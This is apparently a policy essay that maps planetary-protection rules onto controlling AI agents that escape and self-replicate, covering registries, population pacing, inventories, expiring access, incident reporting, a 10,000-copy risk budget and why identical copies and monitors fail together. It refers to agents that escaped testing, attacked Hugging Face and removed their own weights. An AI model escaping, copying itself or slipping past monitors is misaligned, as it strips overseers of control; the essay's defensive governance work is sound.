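In *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues proposed a public registry that would tie every AI system to at least one identified person or company. Their definition of an agent includes agents created by other agents, even exact copies of their creators. Software would check an agent's legal authority whenever the agent acted, and withdrawing that authority would serve as a "legal kill switch". They suggest that organisations deal only with registered agents.

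An escaped agent would have no reason to register its copies, so the registry would help mainly by letting honest businesses turn unregistered agents away. For instance, a hosting company that rented GPUs only to registered agents would be harder for an escaped agent to use, though the agent might steal a registered identity or break into a machine that didn't check for one. Blycha and colleagues accept that some participants will stay outside the system, and they have not yet tested it in practice.

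Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing" to address the danger that a large group of agents might grow where a small one would shrink. A developer would run gradually larger groups in a controlled environment, measure how their hacking ability rises, and estimate the size at which the population could start to grow. The developer would repeat this for each new generation of models, because a population of more capable agents might start to grow at a smaller size.

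The size of the steps would matter. If a developer continued OpenAI's series of 1, 4 and 16 agents, the next groups would have 64, 256 and 1,024 members. In the worked example, where the critical size is about 463, the developer would go straight from a group that would shrink to one that could grow. It would need smaller steps as it approached the estimate, and a much better barrier than the one OpenAI's agents got through. The result would also apply only to the mix of agents tested, because adding a few members with better tools or larger budgets could change it.

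On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Pachocki had suggested using perplexity as the measure. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step when it predicts text, so a lower number means better predictions.

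Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected such a limit to push developers towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This training can make an agent much better at breaking into a server without making it better at predicting the next word in a text.

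Perplexity shares an advantage with spore counts, since two laboratories could test the same model on the same text and compare their results. But a spore count at least includes organisms that might grow, while perplexity does not measure an agent's tools, its bank account or the number of other agents working with it. It would therefore be a poor limit on self-propagation even if nobody tried to cheat.

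### The devices and their AI equivalents

Planetary protection combines several devices, and a regulator could adopt some without the rest.

| Planetary protection | Possible AI version | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Categories by destination | Categories by what an agent can reach and who can stop it | Usable with changes |
| Strict default, with the burden of proof on the sender | Tight restrictions until the developer justifies looser ones | Usable with changes |
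| Cargo inventory | A list of models, running copies, tools and accounts | Usable |
| Limit checked before release | Caps on copies, spending and permissions, backed by replication tests | Usable with changes |
| Planned disposal | Access that expires unless a person renews it | Usable for guarded models, unusable for published ones |
| State authorisation and supervision | A regulator that can inspect a system and refuse permission | Usable with changes |
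| Public reporting | Fast reports of escapes and near misses | Usable with changes |

#### Categories by what an agent can reach

COSPAR can sort missions by destination because a spacecraft bound for Venus cannot quickly divert to Mars. An AI agent can change location within a second, so its category should depend on everywhere it could go with the access it has.

Reid and colleagues divide groups of agents by how much common control exists over them, which provides a starting point for a set of categories. They find that the less common control there is, the less power the organisation running an agent has to fix a problem alone. The first three rows below follow their division. The last row and all the precautions are additions to show how a set of categories might look.

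| Where the agents operate | Who can stop them | Possible precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one organisation | That organisation | Activity records and a tested shutdown procedure |
| On a platform that several organisations share | Each organisation for its own agents, under shared rules | The same, plus registration and an agreed way to report a rogue agent |
| On the open internet | No single authority | The same, plus replication tests and limits on spending and copies |
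| Anywhere, because the weights are public | Nobody, once people have downloaded them | The strictest tests, before publication |

An agent that could move itself down the table would need the precautions for the lowest row it could reach. A company could not claim the first category for an agent with unrestricted internet access, even if its intended task was harmless. COSPAR has a similar rule for orbiters, which requires a team to consider the chance that its spacecraft will hit Mars even if the plan is to stay in orbit.

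#### The burden of proof

A mission to an icy world starts in a strict category, and its team has to justify a lower one. The same rule could apply to AI developers. IDAIS has called for developers to carry the burden of proof, and Anthropic's policy similarly recommends that they make a strong argument.

Someone other than the developer has to judge that argument, because a developer that judges its own case can always convince itself. Anthropic suggests in its own policy that third parties should ideally decide which developers need to argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough.

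It is also unclear what a developer would have to show to leave the strict category. The JUICE team could rely on a study of how slowly debris moves through Ganymede's ice. No similar physical barrier surrounds a capable model, so a developer should not be able to leave the category just because its model failed a few replication tests. A developer could more easily show that a particular agent can't read its own weights, spend money or open an outside connection. The burden of proof is usable if developers must prove that those restrictions hold, and if the agent returns to the strict category when someone removes them.

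Under the EU code, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" by comparing it with an older reference model. Any model that went on sale before the code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having passed the full assessment, if the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. This shortcut saves work on small updates, but regulators should watch it because the comparison helps only if someone tested the older model for the same danger.

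#### The inventory

The requirement to keep an inventory is the easiest rule to adapt. For each agent, the developer would list the model version, the machines it runs on, its tools and passwords, its spending limit and any other agents it can start. Someone would need to be able to find and switch off every copy on the list.

OpenAI's staff missed a version in their first shutdown, which shows why a complete list is worth the effort. Such a list might have shortened the search, although it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

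A regulator could look for undeclared items, like the tardigrades on Beresheet, by comparing the list with other evidence, such as hosting bills or electricity records. If a developer declares 500 GPUs but pays for 800, the regulator should ask about the other 300. An inspector could do this without seeing the weights or knowing how the model works.

A complete inventory of authorised copies would make unauthorised ones easier to recognise, even though no inventory would list hijacked computers.

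#### A limit checked before release

Regulators could adapt the spore limit for spacecraft by capping things that are easy to count. For example, they might allow an agent to start at most 20 others, spend at most $100 a day and run for at most a week. Replication tests would then show whether the agent could get around those caps. Regulators couldn't copy the spore limit directly, because no test can certify that a capable set of weights is safe wherever it runs.

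Something outside the agent should enforce the caps, since altered software could ignore its own counter. For example, a hosting company can enforce a cap of 20 machines by refusing to start the 21st, whether or not the agent cooperates.

The timing of assessments also has to change. Under the EU code, a developer must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market. Earlier in development, it carries out lighter evaluations at points it chooses and explains. Because agents can escape during testing, developers should be required to carry out one of these lighter evaluations before any test in which an agent might reach an outside network.

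#### Planned disposal

Controllers deliberately destroyed the Galileo and Cassini spacecraft while they could still steer them. An AI developer could follow the same principle by making an agent's access end automatically. Its passwords, rented machines and permission to use the model might expire after a day unless a person renewed them. Nobody would then have to find a forgotten version to stop it. Similarly, a satellite could stop running AI models if it stopped receiving a regular signed message from its operator.

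Expiry goes further than an off switch because it would also cover the period before anyone notices a problem. An off switch works only if someone has noticed and can still reach the system. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists a related example, a ban on developing systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of them.

Planned disposal does not work for published weights, because anyone who downloads them can run them without the software that enforces the expiry date. An agent that has copied the weights to its own machine also no longer needs the developer's permission to run. Planned disposal would also disrupt some legitimate users. For example, a hospital's system could stop overnight because an administrator forgot to renew it, so critical services would need more than one person able to renew access.

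#### Authorisation and supervision

AI has no equivalent of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires states to supervise private space activities, but the EU's powers show that a government can supervise AI developers without one. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and keep it off the European market, which is more than any American agency can clearly do to a private spacecraft after launch.

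Banning the sale of a model does not contain it. A developer could obey a European sales ban and still run the model in California, and a copy that escaped from there could reach a European computer in seconds. Supervision would need to cover where the developer trains and tests the model. If large training runs had to be registered, as IDAIS proposes, a government would at least know which companies to visit.

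Lawsuits are another way to govern AI. On 16 November 2026, the State of California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state claims that OpenAI endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A lawsuit can punish a company and set a standard for others, but it comes after the event, so it cannot replace advance permission when the harm might be irreversible.

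The regulator also needs people who understand the evidence. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety rules recommended a safety unit of 100 staff within the AI Office, according to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They expected the strictest duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. With so few companies, the regulator could realistically supervise each one closely, as was possible when two governments sent all the spacecraft to the planets.

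#### Reporting

AI needs much shorter reporting deadlines than COSPAR's six months, and the EU code sets them. A developer must report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model removed its own weights from secure storage. If the breach seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the deadline is two days.

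The deadline starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI took more than three weeks after the June alert to find evidence against its own agents and then told the public the next day, so a five-day limit on reporting would not have helped. A better rule would also set a deadline for investigating serious alerts.

The code's definition of self-exfiltration leaves a gap, because a model with published weights has no secure storage to escape from. If such a model copied itself to a rented server without breaking into anything, the developer might have nothing to report. Regulators could close the gap by asking developers about any unauthorised working copy, however the model obtained the weights.

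The reports should also include near misses. An agent's failed attempt to open an outside connection might not appear in a list of AI incidents, much as Curiosity's drill bits never counted as a violation. Developers may hesitate to describe a weakness publicly before they have repaired it, but they could give a regulator the details at once, and the regulator could publish them later. An open repository like COSPAR's would be a good place to publish them, since other developers could learn which safeguards had failed.

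### A risk budget for 10,000 copies

A regulator might also want to borrow COSPAR's permitted probability, which comes from multiplying the chances at each step towards contamination. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model. Each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of escaping, one escaped copy in ten finds somewhere to run, and one in a hundred of those starts a population that keeps growing. With these invented figures, the yearly risk is

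10,000 × 0.000001 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001

That is 1 in 100,000 per year, or about 1 in 2,000 over 50 years. COSPAR's proposed limit for a Mars mission is 1 in 10,000 over the same period, so the company's risk would be five times the limit. It could comply by running 2,000 copies, or by making escape five times less likely.

The result depends heavily on the escape rate, which is the number that developers know least about.

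| Chance that a copy escapes in a year | Chance of a growing population in a year | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 20 |

If the company's risk of causing a disaster is 0.05%, a hundredfold overestimate would put it at 5%, and a hundredfold underestimate would put it at one-twentieth of COSPAR's limit.

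The company could not quickly confirm the escape rate by observation. If all 10,000 copies ran for a year without an escape, it could say with 95% confidence that the yearly rate was below about 3 in 10,000. That limit is 300 times the one-in-a-million rate in the example, and at that limit the chance of a growing population over 50 years would be 14%. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, the company would need about three million copy-years with no escapes. That would mean running 10,000 copies for 300 years, and the company would replace the model many times in that period.

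A permitted probability therefore cannot yet serve as a pass mark for AI, but the calculation can still help a developer choose between precautions. Halving the number of copies halves the estimated risk whatever the escape rate, if the other factors stay the same. Halving the chance that an escaped copy finds a machine to run on has the same effect, which is a reason to involve hosting companies as well as developers.

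### Why identical copies fail together

Even the 300-year figure is too optimistic, because it treats each copy as a separate trial. Copies of a model have the same weights and often the same software, so whatever makes one misbehave may affect all the others. The cause might be a faulty update, a message that reaches every copy, or a newly discovered weakness in the software that contains them. A year without trouble shows that no such event happened that year, so it is closer to one observation than to 10,000.

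Suppose the copies can escape only through an event that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year and releases all 10,000 at once. The average is still one escape per hundred years. But almost every year would pass with no escapes, and then 10,000 would happen on the same day, rather than one about every century as in the first version of the budget.

The simple budget overstates how often an escape would happen, since escapes of any kind are much rarer in the second case, but it badly understates the consequences. If one copy in ten found a machine, there would be 1,000 working copies. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, that is more than twice the number at which a cooperating population starts to grow, and a single copy would be far below that number. The 1% chance of sustained growth, which might be reasonable for one copy, would therefore no longer apply. Security staff would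 also have to find a thousand rogue agents instead of one, which they could deal with in an afternoon.

Safeguards can fail together. If three independent monitors each miss 1% of escape attempts, all three will miss about one attempt in a million. If the monitors are three copies of one model, they may all miss the same attempts, which would leave the combined failure rate at 1%. A developer that multiplied the three rates would then underestimate the combined failure rate by a factor of 10,000.

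Spores on one lander share some risk, since they may all end up in the same damp soil, but altering one lander does not change the spores on another. AI developers often update every copy of a system at once. They could lower the shared risk by sending each update to a few copies first and waiting before updating the rest, by using monitors built on different models, and by giving groups of agents separate passwords and networks. A regulator could check for all three measures without knowing the escape rate.
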